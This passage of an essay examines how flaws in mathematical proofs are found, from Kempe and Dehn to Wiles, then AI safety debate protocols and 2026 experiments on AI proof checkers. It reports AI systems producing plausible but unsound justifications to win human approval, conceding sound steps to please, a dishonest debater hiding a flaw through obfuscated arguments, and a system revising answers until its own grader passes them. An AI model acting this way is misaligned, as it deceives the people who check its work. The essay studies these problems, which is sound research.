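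Each swap is safe alone, but the proof's hidden assumption is that both are safe together. Sipka, in *Alfred Bray Kempe's "Proof" of the Four-Color Theorem*, reproduces the map that Heawood published in 1890, in which B's blue-green region touches E's blue-yellow region. At their common border a green country meets a yellow one, and the two swaps turn both blue. Making the swaps one after the other does not help, because the first may break the connection that made the second safe. This problem does not arise with four neighbours, because one swap is always enough. With five neighbours and four colours, as Rutherford (2026) points out in *The Four Colour Theorem at Fifty*, one colour has to appear twice, so Kempe had to remove blue from two places.

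Sipka suggests two reasons why readers missed this. Kempe's paper is almost entirely prose, and its 16 diagrams mostly illustrate definitions, so he never showed the method at work on a complicated map. Readers who tested it on a handful of maps would probably have been reassured. Wolfram's *Four-Coloring Planar Graphs*, an interactive demonstration, applies the method to networks in which each point stands for a country. The method works very well on most of them, including random ones, but fails on one with 17 points. It would have been more useful to ask whether the reason for allowing the second swap still held after the first.

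Heawood's map is a local counterexample, since four colours suffice for it. Kempe reported the error to the London Mathematical Society himself and said that he could not correct it. Heawood saved enough of the argument to prove that five colours always suffice. *Wolfgang Haken and the Four-Color Problem* (Wilson, 2016) traces how Kempe's ideas resurfaced in the computer-assisted proof of 1976. According to MacTutor, Charles de la Vallée Poussin pointed out the same error in 1896, apparently unaware of Heawood's paper. At least two people found the flaw independently within 17 years of Kempe's proof, which suggests that anyone who examined that step closely could have found it.

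### A gap that took decades to fill

Max Dehn's lemma concerns discs in three-dimensional spaces. Such a disc can be pictured as a flexible film stretched across a loop of wire. Dehn claimed that if the film passes through itself, but not at the wire, then the same loop also bounds a film that does not pass through itself anywhere. In *Max Dehn and Helmut Kneser in 1929*, Rowe describes Dehn's argument as fairly complicated cutting and pasting.

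Kneser relied on the lemma in a lecture in 1928. When the printed version was already in production, he added a note, which Hofmann and Betsch (2025) quote in full in *Hellmuth Kneser*. He gave the page of the faulty paragraph, said that counterexamples showed its reasoning could not be corrected, and warned that his own results were now unproved too. He did not name a condition that would have repaired the paragraph. Since the lemma is true, the counterexamples must have refuted a step in the proof rather than the lemma itself.

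Dehn and Kneser then exchanged letters about examples, so this case also includes a dialogue between an author and a challenger, but the letters did not establish whether the lemma was true. Rowe thinks Dehn probably came to believe it was false. Dehn drew a diagram of how a film might cross itself. A film matching the diagram would have refuted the lemma, but in 1935 Ingebrigt Johansson found a test for such diagrams, which showed that no such film exists. Papakyriakopoulos (1958) dates his proof of the lemma to the summer of 1956, more than a quarter of a century after Kneser's note. Filling the gap took longer than finding it through questioning, and it required new mathematics.

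The 19 years before Kneser's note are weaker evidence against human readers than they seem. Gordon's *3-Dimensional Topology up to 1960* (1999) lists only about half a dozen papers on three-dimensional spaces up to the end of the First World War, and very few more in the next decade, so few people had a reason to work through Dehn's proof. B. L. van der Waerden wrote soon after Kneser's discovery that the gap had long been known. Rowe finds the remark curious, but if van der Waerden was right, other readers had seen the problem and never published it.

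### A counterexample that the authors did not accept

Unlike Heawood and Kneser, Simpson could not point to the place where the proof he disputed failed. The theorem was meant to make precise Alexander Grothendieck's idea connecting homotopy types with ∞-groupoids. A homotopy type describes a shape while ignoring stretching and bending. An ∞-groupoid is, roughly, an algebraic record of the points in a shape, the paths between them, the deformations of one path into another, and so on without end. Mikhail Kapranov and Vladimir Voevodsky announced the theorem in 1989 and published the full paper in 1991.

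In October 1998 Simpson posted an argument implying that the main result of Kapranov and Voevodsky's paper was false. Voevodsky (2014), in *Univalent Foundations*, recalls that he and Kapranov had already considered a similar objection and convinced each other that it did not apply. He remained sure of this until the autumn of 2013. He blames the delay partly on Simpson not having shown where the mistake in the original paper was, which meant it could equally have been in Simpson's counterexample. He also blames the strong reputations that he and Kapranov had by then. Other researchers had enough doubts to stop using the theorem, but nobody challenged them about it.

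A counterexample to an abstract theorem is itself an argument, so each side can suspect the other's argument of being wrong unless someone applies the proof to the counterexample to find the step that fails, as Lakatos's teacher did. The faulty step was hard to identify even afterwards. In *Publications*, a list of his papers, Voevodsky warns readers that the theorem is false but says only that the error "probably lies in the proof of Lemma 3.4". The authors' mistaken assumption is therefore less certain than Kempe's, although this is the only one of the six cases in which the main theorem was false.

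Voevodsky wrote a paper in 1992–93 that he and two colleagues used to get round Bloch's faulty lemma. From 1993 onwards, several groups of mathematicians studied the paper in seminars and used it in their research, but none of them noticed that its proof of a key lemma was wrong. Voevodsky discovered the mistake only in 1999–2000, when he lectured on the material while Deligne took notes and checked every step. The lemma could not be saved as stated, but a weaker and more complicated one was enough for every application, and Voevodsky published the corrected argument in 2006.

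This is better evidence than Dehn's case that specialists can study a proof without checking it, because people were undoubtedly reading this paper. According to Voevodsky, people hardly ever check a technical argument in detail if it is hard to follow, resembles arguments they know to be correct, and comes from an author they trust. He told Quanta Magazine (2015) that he feared "an accumulation of mistakes", since a flaw in one proof affects every proof that relies on it. Kneser's results had depended on Dehn's in this way. The mistake Suslin found in Bloch's paper left almost all of its claims unsupported, and the new proof replaced a single paragraph with 30 pages.

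### Katz's questions to Wiles

Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in non-zero integers when n is greater than 2. In a series of lectures in Cambridge in the summer of 1993, Andrew Wiles announced a proof that many elliptic curves are modular, enough of them to imply Fermat's theorem (Rubin and Silverberg, 1994). Elliptic curves are given by certain cubic equations, and a modular one corresponds to a function with a great deal of symmetry. The lectures outlined the proof, but the details were in a 200-page manuscript that Wiles had not yet released.

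The journal *Inventiones Mathematicae* divided the manuscript among six referees, including Nick Katz, a colleague of Wiles's at Princeton. According to the blog (Roughly) Daily, Katz and the French mathematician Luc Illusie spent two months checking every logical step in Katz's portion. When they could not follow a step, Katz emailed Wiles, who sent back a fix. In late August, one of the fixes did not work. The proof needed an upper bound on the size of a Selmer group, an algebraic object that Wiles had attached to a modular form, and his method did not establish the bound.

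Of the cases in the table, Katz's review is the closest to adversarial dialogue, though unlike the challenger in the order-396 dialogue, Katz did not know beforehand where the fault lay. He mostly asked for justifications, and knew the subject well enough to judge the answers. This took a lot of expert time, with two specialists spending two months on one of six portions.

The lecture audience never had the details, so it would be unfair to say that it failed where Katz succeeded. To isolate the effect of asking questions, we would have to compare Katz with a referee who read the same pages just as carefully but never wrote to Wiles. That referee might well have stopped at the same line. The emails added Wiles's replies, which separated the omissions he could fill at once from the one he could not.

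Katz also had no counterexample, and Lambda, a pupil in Lakatos's dialogue, expected doubters without one to lose. But a referee is in a stronger position, because an author who wants the paper published has to answer. Simpson had a counterexample but no comparable way to make Kapranov and Voevodsky go back through their proof with him.

Wiles and Richard Taylor completed the proof in September 1994. Faltings (1995), in *The Proof of Fermat's Last Theorem by R. Taylor and A. Wiles*, says that their joint paper avoids the gap rather than closing it. Taylor and Wiles proved a structural property of certain algebras built from modular forms, which gave the required bound without the method that had failed. A review reproduced on the course page *Math 252* describes the published proof as very close to the outline in the lectures.

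### How often published papers contain errors

Famous cases are weak evidence about ordinary papers. *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?* (Castillo-Ramirez, 2026) provides some limited evidence about ordinary ones. Alonso Castillo-Ramirez, a mathematician at the University of Guadalajara, spent several months using AI to check a few dozen published papers on subjects of personal interest. The AI reported a mistake in five of them, and Castillo-Ramirez confirmed all five.

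One was a 2023 paper by Castillo-Ramirez and Ramón Ruiz-Medina. According to ChatGPT 5.6 Sol, the proof of Theorem 17 misdescribes the kernels of some of the transformations it uses, but the theorem still seems to hold with the correct description. Ruiz-Medina had noticed the same problem a few months earlier. Some of the other reports were more serious and gave counterexamples to the theorems as stated.

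If "a few dozen" means 36, then 14% of the papers contained a confirmed mistake. A random sample of that size would give a 95% confidence interval of about 5% to 30%, but this sample was not random, because Castillo-Ramirez chose the papers and had wondered for some time whether the calculation in the 2023 paper was right. The 14% also includes both repairable slips and false theorems. It may be too low even for these papers, because nobody knows how many mistakes the AI missed, and Castillo-Ramirez warns that a paper can be wrong even if the AI finds nothing.

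Five correct reports out of five is encouraging, but it does not show that false alarms are rare. A checker that was wrong three times in ten would still get five in a row right about one time in six. But false alarms may waste little time, because Castillo-Ramirez can verify a specific objection, such as a lemma that fails for n = 2, in a few minutes, whereas certifying every proof in a paper could take weeks.

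A proof can contain errors even if it appears in a prestigious journal or reaches a true conclusion. People who check mathematics by computer have found missing hypotheses in papers from the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal. Rutherford notes that the hand-checked parts of the 1976 four colour proof contained more errors than the machine-checked parts, although all the errors could be repaired.

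### Errors and questions that left no record

The table can include only errors that somebody found. Its longest delay before a first report is 19 years, but an unnoticed error from 1910 would already have lasted more than a century, so an average of the listed times would be too short. The theorems' fame also skews the times. Well-known theorems attract more readers, which should help expose errors, but their proofs also tend to be longer and use newer methods, which makes errors easier to miss. It is hard to say which effect is larger.

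These cases also don't show how often specific questions succeed. In most of them, someone found the gap by pointing to a particular step, but that is partly true by definition, since finding a gap means saying where it is. The record would look the same if a thousand other readers had asked equally specific questions and learned nothing. In a rare documented failure, Kapranov and Voevodsky privately raised roughly the right objection to their own proof and talked each other out of it. We know this only because Voevodsky later admitted it.

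Story edited Kempe's paper, and seminar groups worked through Voevodsky's, yet none of them reported the faults. Acceptance by such readers is therefore weak evidence that anyone has tested each step. The detailed readings by Katz and Deligne did lead to the discovery of real gaps, but two cases are far too few to give a success rate, especially since they became known because they succeeded.

Journals rarely publish corrections, and many mistakes known to experts are never written down, according to Castillo-Ramirez, who proposes a public record, attached to each paper, of reported mistakes and whether anyone has confirmed or fixed them. Such a record would help, but to measure how well questioning works, it would also have to list the challenges that found no mistakes.

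## What theory says a questioner can and cannot find

Neither theory nor the historical record can give a success rate for questioning, but theory shows what the rate depends on and when further questions stop helping.

### Prover and Skeptic

In *The Dialogical Roots of Deduction* (2021), the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes describes a proof as one side of a dialogue. A Prover tries to establish a conclusion. A Skeptic grants the premises, then accepts each further step only if it must be true given everything already granted. The Skeptic can ask why a step follows, or offer a counterexample in which the earlier statements hold and the new one fails. A written proof contains the Prover's lines and answers to the questions the Prover expected.

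The Prover and the Skeptic are only partly opponents. The Prover gains nothing worthwhile by getting a bad step past the Skeptic, and proof becomes impossible if the Skeptic never stops asking "why?" On this account, a hidden assumption stays hidden when the Skeptic would have granted it without being asked.

Because developers train language models partly on human approval, the Prover may produce a fluent justification for a step it has not established. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), expect that where nobody knows the right answer, training will tend to reward whatever sounds plausible to the people supervising it. Tanswell and Berg, in *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics* (2025), quote an early comparison of chatbots in which the solutions were often long, detailed and professional in tone, but completely wrong. Current models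 make far fewer such mistakes, but the incentive to sound plausible remains.

A Prover trained to please may also give in too easily. Suppose, for illustration, that a Prover withdraws 90% of faulty steps when challenged, but also 60% of sound ones. A withdrawal then multiplies the odds that the step is faulty by only 1.5. If the Prover withdrew only 10% of sound steps, the factor would be 9. With an agreeable Prover, the challenger learns little from the concession itself and has to examine the reason given for it.

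### How much more rounds can add

Suppose each round of questioning independently has probability p of exposing a particular gap. The chance that k rounds all miss it is (1 − p)^k, so the chance of finding it is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With invented values of p = 0.4 and k = 5, that is about 92%. This model is only an illustration. Estimating p takes experiments on proofs whose gaps the experimenters already know.

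Now suppose that 30% of gaps rest on assumptions the challenger shares and so never questions. In five rounds, the challenger finds 92% of the other 70%, or about 65% of all the gaps. In ten rounds it finds just under 70%, and further rounds cannot raise the total above 70%.

Even a partial blind spot slows the search. If half the gaps have p = 0.7 and the other half have p = 0.1, the average is still 0.4, but the challenger finds only 70% of the gaps in five rounds. It finds nearly all the easy ones and 41% of the hard ones.

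Changing the challenger can help more than adding rounds. Two challengers with unrelated blind spots, each asking questions for five rounds, together find 87% of the gaps, while one challenger finds just under 70% in ten rounds. Two sessions of the same AI model would probably find fewer than two unrelated challengers, because they are likely to share many blind spots.

Blind spots also weaken the evidence we get when a challenger finds nothing. If a proof has a 50% chance of containing a gap, five fruitless rounds reduce that chance to 7% when the challenger has no blind spots, but only to 26% when there are 30% of gaps it cannot see. In the second case, even unlimited further rounds would leave the chance at 23%.

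### Debates that a weak judge can settle

In the model above, each round is a fresh attempt, but a challenger can also use each answer to choose the next question. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, worked out how much this can achieve in principle. They proposed training AI systems by having two of them argue in front of a human judge who could not answer the question alone.

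One of their examples is counting primes. In a small version, Alice claims that there are 26 primes below 100, and Bob knows that there are 25. Alice has to count each half separately, and claims 15 primes below 50 and 11 from 50 to 99. The first count is right, so Bob disputes the second. Alice must then split the 11 into counts for 50–74 and 75–99, and Bob again picks the half with the false count. Alice can choose which half gets the extra prime but cannot get rid of it. After six splits, Alice is left claiming that 91 is prime, and the judge rules for Bob because 91 = 7 × 13.

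The judge has checked six additions and one number instead of a hundred numbers. Doubling the range adds only one split, so a debate about 2ⁿ numbers takes about n splits.

The general theorem concerns PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve using an amount of memory that grows polynomially with the size of the problem, even if the computation takes exponentially long. For every such problem, a polynomial-time judge can reach the right answer through a debate of polynomial length if both sides play optimally. A polynomial-time judge that can only check a single submitted answer is limited to the class NP, which complexity theorists believe is smaller.

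"Best play" is a demanding assumption. The theorem puts no limit on the debaters' computing power, so Bob always knows which half contains the false count. The judge must also decide the last step correctly.

Irving and colleagues imagine applying debate to a proof thousands of pages long, in a subject the judge has never studied. One debater names Lemma 23.8 on page 1729 as the first mistake, and the other replies that it follows from an earlier theorem and a definition. They continue until they disagree about a single inference that the judge can check, perhaps without understanding all the words in it. By calling the lemma the *first* mistake, the debater accepts everything before it as correct, which prevents an endless series of new objections.

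A dispute like this can expose a hidden assumption. In the order-396 count, a debater could grant the number of subgroups and dispute only the total, which would force the defender to state that the subgroups do not overlap. But the debater first has to know which inference to dispute.

Irving and colleagues also worry that a judge who already believes a falsehood may not be persuaded otherwise, because a debate follows only one line of argument. They suggest a majority vote among several judges, but this does not help if most of them believe the same falsehood.

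### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Barnes and Christiano tested debate with people as debaters and judges, mostly on physics problems. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate, even for an opponent who knew the conclusion was wrong. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem. Their example from formal logic shows how to construct such an argument.

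1. Alice wants to defend a false claim, F, and picks a statement A that has an even chance of being true as far as either debater can tell.
2. Alice asserts "A" and "if A, then F", which together imply F. Exactly one of them is false. If A is false, it is the first, and if A is true, it is the second.
3. To support "A", Alice picks another even-chance statement, B. The two supporting claims are "B implies A" and "if B implies A, then A". Together they imply A, and if A is false, exactly one of them is false, depending on B. Alice supports "if A, then F" in the same way, using a third statement, C.
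4. Alice keeps going. Each level has twice as many statements as the one before, and exactly one of them is false.

After ten levels there are 1,024 statements. Bob is certain that one is false, but any particular statement has a 99.9% chance of being true. Checking 100 at random finds the false one about 10% of the time. Bob cannot narrow the search by halves, as in the prime-counting debate, because choosing the correct half at the first split requires knowing whether A is true.

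Real mathematics has similar cases. A quick test shows that RSA-2048, a 617-digit number, is not prime, but nobody knows its factors. Alice could claim that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false, but he would have to be able to factor the number to say reliably which one. Barnes and Christiano do not think this example would fool a judge, since the honest argument, a proof that the test works, looks quite different from Alice's. They found no such difference in the physics problems, where the honest arguments were also long and depended on many steps.

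A judge therefore faces two situations that look alike. In one, the argument is flawed and an honest opponent cannot find the flaw. In the other, the argument is sound and a dishonest opponent claims that it must contain a flaw somewhere. Almost every step the judge checks will be correct in either case. An honest author could help the judge tell them apart by showing that the opponent should have been able to find any flaw, but the author may know this only from experience that is hard to explain.

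A person who doubts an AI-written proof may end up in Bob's position, much as Simpson did with Kapranov and Voevodsky's theorem. This can happen without anyone intending to deceive. If a model revises a long proof until every passage looks right, any remaining error is likely to be one that inspection does not reveal.

A challenger in this position should not drop the suspicion because of a series of good answers. Barnes and Christiano conclude that we can trust a large argument only if a random search would probably find a flaw, either because the argument is short enough or because only many flaws would make it fail. One flaw can break a proof in which every step is necessary, so such a proof has to be short enough to search. The challenger can ask for a shorter proof or one with a different approach. Testing the theorem on special cases may also help, because a global counterexample refutes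 the theorem wherever the flaw in the proof is.

### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) changes the rules so that Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, breaks a claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, gives each one a probability of being true. Alice then disputes one estimate as too high or too low. The debate moves to that subclaim, which Alice breaks down in turn, and at the bottom level a human judgement replaces Bob's estimate. Alice earns points for correctly predicting the direction of Bob's errors, with more points for bigger errors.

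Suppose Alice presents ten subclaims, one of them false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. Alice can do no better than pick one at random. The subclaim she picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If Alice hides the flaw the same way at the next level, the error shrinks to about 1 point. Alice therefore gains very little by making an argument too complicated for either debater to check.

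The protocol gives each side a guarantee. An honest prover earns at least a certain minimum reward against any estimator, however powerful, if the prover can answer every subclaim correctly and its argument is stable in a sense explained below. For every prover, there is also an estimator of limited size that limits the prover's average reward to roughly that minimum times the share of questions the prover answers correctly, even if the prover's arguments are unstable or obfuscated. The estimator's size grows exponentially with the number of subclaims at each level, so the prover can introduce only a few at a time.

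These are guarantees about average rewards over many questions, which is what developers need for training. They are less useful to someone checking one proof, because Bob can win by being suitably unsure of every step, without finding the hidden assumption.

Bob's strategy is also hard to obtain. Brown-Cohen and colleagues construct it by a procedure that needs the true answers at each stage, so nobody could run it. They prove that a good estimator of limited size exists, but one would have to find it by training. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained agents to play such games and found that the agents settled into degenerate strategies that exploited weaknesses in the estimator or conveyed no information.

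Stability is the condition that causes trouble for mathematics. An argument is ρ-stable if errors of at most ε in Bob's estimates for the subclaims lead to an error of at most ρε in the resulting probability for the main claim. When ρ is small, small doubts about the subclaims cannot add up to a large doubt about the main claim.

Suppose a true claim has nine true subclaims and holds if any five of them do. To overturn it, Bob has to cast doubt on five subclaims at once, so ρ is 9/5, or 1.8. If a proof has nine steps and all are necessary, ρ is 9. Bob can assert that exactly one step is wrong and that each step is equally likely to be wrong. His estimate for each step is then off by only 1/9, but together his estimates give the proof no chance of being correct.

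The number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows in proportion to ρᵈ, where d is the number of levels. With three levels, ρᵈ is about 6 for the five-out-of-nine argument and 729 for the proof. If Bob chose subclaims to check at random, the figure would also be 9³ = 729. By this measure, the protocol is no better than random checking for an argument in which every step is necessary, even if the argument is correct and the prover knows it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite mathematical proofs as an example of arguments that depend precisely on each subclaim. They suggest that debaters might have to prove mathematical subclaims in Lean and use prover-estimator debate for the rest.

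### A missing condition in the theorem about debate

The main theorem about prover-estimator debate, which appeared in June 2025, contained an error that came from how Brown-Cohen and colleagues had defined stability. They corrected it in July 2026.

The original definition used conditional probabilities, which are Bob's estimates for each subclaim given the answers to the earlier ones. It was about what happens to the main claim if all of these estimates are close to the truth. The corrected argument uses marginal probabilities, which are Bob's overall estimates for each subclaim.

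In the five-out-of-nine argument, the error in Bob's estimate for the main claim depends on whether he treats the subclaims as correlated. Suppose all nine subclaims are true, but Bob puts a 90% chance on all nine being true and a 10% chance on all nine being false. His estimate for each subclaim is off by 10 percentage points, and so is his estimate for the main claim. If he had given each subclaim an independent 10% chance of being false, his estimate for the main claim would have been off by only about 0.09 points.

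The original definition does not cover Bob's linked doubts. When the first subclaim comes out false, Bob is certain that the second is false too, and that conditional estimate is as wrong as it can be. But the first subclaim comes out false only one time in ten, so Alice can seldom exploit the mistake. An argument could therefore count as very stable under the original definition even though Bob could do much more damage to it than the definition allowed for. The change of definition suggests the hidden assumption was that Bob would not link errors in this way.

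The repair resembles Lakatos's lemma-incorporation, because the proof uses the new condition. Alice now disputes the marginal estimate furthest from the truth, and stability limits how wrong the main claim can be if even that estimate is nearly right. The new theorem is also more modest. The first version assumed that ρ was less than 1, so that errors shrank between the subclaims and the main claim. Under the new definition, ρ is at least 1 for any argument that could fail, since Bob can always put a small probability on a combination of errors that would overturn it.

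Brown-Cohen and colleagues thank Beth Barnes for probing the stability requirement. They also thank Lean for exposing gaps in Irving's understanding of earlier versions of the proof, though those gaps may not have involved this error.

The first version also proposed making arguments stable by taking a vote among many independent pieces of evidence for each subclaim. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, a post by a student working independently, shows that if the pieces of evidence share a blind spot, adding more eventually stops lowering the risk of a wrong result. If their errors have a correlation of just 0.01, no amount of evidence is worth more than 100 independent pieces. The 70% ceiling in the model of repeated questioning has the same cause.

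### Whether checking can turn a model's output into a proof

Tanswell and Berg argue that mathematical justification requires more than a low error rate, so even a very reliable way of checking a model's proofs would not be enough. They compare such a check to the Miller–Rabin test, which can establish that a number is prime to any level of probability short of certainty. Mathematicians do not accept the test as a proof, even though a long proof may be more likely to contain a mistake. One proposal they discuss for what else is required is Kenny Easwaran's transferability, which means that an expert can become convinced of the conclusion just by considering the steps of the proof.

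Tanswell and Berg first argue that nobody gets this kind of justification from a model's proof without reading it. A model learns from finitely many examples, which always fit more than one rule. It might have learned an operation that agrees with addition everywhere except on line 1,389 of a proof, where 2 + 2 = 5. A person could conceivably have done the same, but they reply that people share a biology and a culture, and have long experience of using concepts in the same way.

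They then argue that reading the proof does not solve the problem. People are bad at watching for rare errors, and mathematicians' reading habits are suited to catching the kinds of mistakes mathematicians make. A model may go wrong in a routine passage that an expert would skim, and its prose will sound just as authoritative there. They use Cory Doctorow's term "reverse centaur" for this arrangement, in which the machine does the creative work and the person is left to catch its errors.

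This second argument shows that checking is difficult, but their conclusion follows only if it is impossible. Readers can check a short proof, such as one showing that a permutation of 12 objects cannot have order 33, whoever or whatever wrote it. Tanswell and Berg accept that "a proof is a proof" if people can check it in the usual way, but think this is largely an illusion once a proof becomes complicated. Long proofs written by humans are also hard to check, as the history of Voevodsky's faulty lemma shows.

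They answer that human errors are at least familiar. But familiarity can also hide errors, because readers are least likely to question what they would have assumed themselves. A model's strange mistake may be easier to notice than a natural one, if someone reads the line it is on.

The worry about deviant rules also weakens when someone reads the proof. A reader who reaches "2 + 2 = 5" applies their own understanding of addition, whatever rule the model has learned. The worry is more serious for unfamiliar definitions, where a model and a reader could use the same word differently for many pages, as Cauchy and his later readers may have done with "convergent". A challenger can ask for the definition and try it on an example.

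Tanswell and Berg also predict that checking will become harder as models improve, because people struggle to stay alert for rare errors. Even so, fewer errors may get through. Suppose (again with invented figures) that the share of proofs that are faulty falls from 20% to 2%, while the share of faulty proofs that the checker misses rises from 20% to 60%. The share of all proofs that are faulty and still pass then falls from 4% to 1.2%. This answers the practical worry but not the philosophical one about the kind of justification a reader gets.

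They leave interactive use of models, including adversarial dialogue, for future work. Questioning a model may help the reader stay alert, because it is a more definite task than waiting for an error to appear. But the reader also has to check the model's answers. The questioning succeeds when the reader can verify each disputed step without relying on the model. The reader's justification then comes from the proof itself, as transferability requires.

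A reader who stops sooner, because the model has answered five rounds of questions without a mistake, has evidence more like a result from the Miller–Rabin primality test, but weaker. Each random round of that test exposes any given composite number with probability at least 3/4, so the chance that five rounds all miss it is at most 1 in 1,024. Nobody has a comparable bound for a human challenger, who may have no chance of noticing some gaps.

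## Experiments on finding known flaws in written proofs

Theory does not establish how often a round of checking exposes a given flaw, but experimenters can measure this using proofs whose flaws they already know. They count how many flawed proofs a checker accepts and how many sound proofs it rejects from a matching set.

Four sets of experiments from 2026 use AI models to check proofs with known flaws. They have no human challenger, so they can't show how much a person gains from dialogue. The most direct experiment would give mathematicians these proofs and let half of the mathematicians question the author while the other half only read. Collins and colleagues studied mathematicians working with chatbots in 2024, but those chatbots are long out of date. A human challenger can still use the 2026 experiments by giving a model the same instructions and judging the objections it raises.

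Some of these papers call an accepted flawed proof a false positive and others call it a false negative, so "missed flaw" and "wrongly rejected proof" are simpler terms.

### How well the flaws are known

Hard2Verify is a collection of 200 competition proofs written by AI models, in which experts labelled every step as correct or incorrect. The experts found no fault in 42. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) used these labels as the answer key in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, so they re-examined all 200 proofs and concluded that five of the 42 were also flawed. A human expert confirmed the changes to the labels.

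One of the five is about a large rectangle cut into smaller ones, no three of which share a corner. The proof claims that every cut runs right across the large rectangle, so the pieces are parallel strips. This is supposedly because, if a vertical cut stopped partway, the piece above or below its end would also have a corner there, so three pieces would share a corner. A square cut in half horizontally, with only its lower half then cut vertically, is a counterexample. The vertical cut stops at the centre of the square, which is a corner of both lower pieces but only the midpoint of a side of the upper one. The hidden assumption was that a cut cannot end in the middle of a neighbour's side. A challenger would have found it by trying the simplest arrangement that is not a set of strips, which needs only three pieces.

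These corrections give a rough benchmark for human readers. The annotators had rejected 158 of the 163 proofs now known to be flawed, or 97%. The true figure is lower if the re-examination also missed flaws. The figure also comes from competition problems, which have published solutions, unlike research problems.

### Strict checkers miss less and reject more

*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on AI-written proofs of olympiad-level problems. Human experts had graded most of the proofs from 0 to 7, and only a 7 counted as sound. Each model's score was the average of the share of sound proofs it accepted and the share of flawed proofs it rejected, so guessing would score 50%. Scores ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B, a small open model, to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Stronger models have since replaced the best ones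 in this test.

The wording of the prompt made a large difference. One prompt demanded a strict step-by-step evaluation, and with it most models caught almost all the flawed proofs but also rejected many sound ones. This prompt lowered GPT-5.2's average score by 27%. Naik and colleagues suggest that a checker working step by step may overlook a part of the proof that resolves an apparent problem elsewhere.

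Dang, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping the Cognitive Well*, measured the same trade-off on 1,000 of these graded proofs, using Gemini 2.5 Pro. They counted proofs graded 6 or 7 as sound, so the last row of the table, from Naik and colleagues, is not strictly comparable with the others.

| Checker | Flawed proofs caught | Sound proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Strict grader | 83% | 26% |
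| Strict grader that also sees three other attempts at the problem | 73% | 9% |
| Standard grader with a reference solution | 68% | 6% |
| Twelve checks with varied instructions (GPT-OSS-120B) | 86% | 14% |

The standard grader missed almost a third of the flawed proofs, even though it had a correct solution to compare them with. If half of a batch of proofs were flawed, about 19% of the proofs the strict grader accepted would be flawed, compared with 25% for the standard grader. But about a quarter of the proofs the strict grader rejected would be sound, compared with 8% for the standard grader.

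The better choice depends on what happens after a wrong rejection. In a dialogue, the author has to give one more answer and the challenger has to read it, so strictness does little harm as long as the author doesn't abandon a sound step. Dang and colleagues use the strict grader for a similar reason. In their system, a rejection only starts another attempt, while accepting a flawed proof ends the search.

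A checker's approval is much weaker evidence that a proof is correct when the author has revised the proof to satisfy that checker. Dang and colleagues describe an earlier system that kept revising its solutions until its own grader gave full marks five times. It did this on 28 of 30 hard problems, but most of those solutions were completely wrong. Dang and colleagues call this trap a "cognitive well".

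They also examined one false solution of this kind in detail. It included an admission that the final step was unproved, yet the grader accepted the solution in 6 of 20 trials. When they deleted the admission, the grader never accepted it. Their explanation is that the admission led the grader to check only whether the partial results were true, not whether they proved the theorem. A challenger who questions only individual lines can make the same mistake.

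### Research proofs

Competition proofs are short and use familiar methods. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) instead compares two ways of checking research papers, using 100 papers whose authors had later posted corrections, with 109 known errors between them. In direct judging, a model reads the paper and lists its errors. In pseudo-formalisation, a model first rewrites the proof as a series of small blocks, each with its premises, its conclusion and an argument in ordinary language. The model then checks each block separately, assuming that the blocks it relies on are correct, and a last step selects the objections that matter.

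With GPT-5.4 mini as the model, both methods still missed roughly 40% of the errors after eight runs, although pseudo-formalisation found more. On the competition proofs in Hard2Verify, both had found about 90% of the faulty steps. The true miss rate may be higher than 40%, because a checker got credit for naming the right lemma even if it misidentified the error, and the test could include only errors that somebody had already noticed.

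This test can't measure the false-alarm rate. Both methods raised several objections per paper that matched no known error, but some of those objections may have pointed to real errors that the authors had not mentioned.

Barkallah and colleagues built a second, smaller test from First Proof, a project in which mathematicians set AI systems unpublished research problems and other mathematicians refereed the answers. They kept 16 answers on which the referees agreed, 13 flawed and 3 sound. The referees' reports contained 24 distinct errors, and an error counted as found only if the checker gave both its location and the right reason for objecting. In a single run with GPT-5.5, pseudo-formalisation found 66% of the errors and direct judging found 54%. For each method, nearly a quarter of the objections matched nothing in the referees' reports.

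Repeating the direct judgement found almost no further errors, and repeating the block checks raised the total only from 66% to 71%. As the model with blind spots predicts, a checker that has missed a research-level error once tends to miss it again.

### Separating the search from the judgement

In the experiments by Nie and colleagues, one model call looks for possible errors in the whole proof and then in smaller and smaller parts of it. Separate calls classify each suspected error, given the full proof, as imaginary, minor or serious enough to invalidate the argument. The system repeats this classification 16 times for each suspected error and rejects the proof if any one error gets enough votes as serious.

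The researchers limited how many sound proofs could be wrongly rejected, then counted the flawed proofs caught. They chose fairly weak models to imitate problems beyond a checker's own ability. With the limit at 5%, gpt-oss-120b caught 38% of the flawed proofs of Putnam problems when it voted 16 times on each whole proof, and 70% when it searched for errors and judged them in separate steps. On 94 answers to First Proof problems, the figures were 36% and 58%. Training the model to judge suspected errors raised the 58% to 62%.

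If one research proof in ten is sound and an expert reads only the proofs that the checker passes, the expert would read about seven proofs for each sound one with whole-proof voting, and about five with the separated method. Either method would save time, but most of the proofs they read would still be flawed.

More votes did not close the gap. When gpt-oss-120b voted 64 times on each whole proof instead of 16, its detection rate fell from 41% to 40% on the Putnam problems and stayed at 36% on First Proof.

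Nie and colleagues set the rejection threshold using the same proofs on which they measured performance, which inflates the results. When they instead set it using 100 other Putnam proofs, the separated method caught 45 of 58 flawed proofs and rejected 2 of 50 sound ones, so most of the improvement remained.

One comparison, on Hard2Verify, comes close to testing dialogue because one of the methods was a debate among several copies of gpt-oss-120b about whether a proof was correct.

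| Method | Flawed proofs caught, no sound proof rejected | Flawed proofs caught, at most 5% of sound proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
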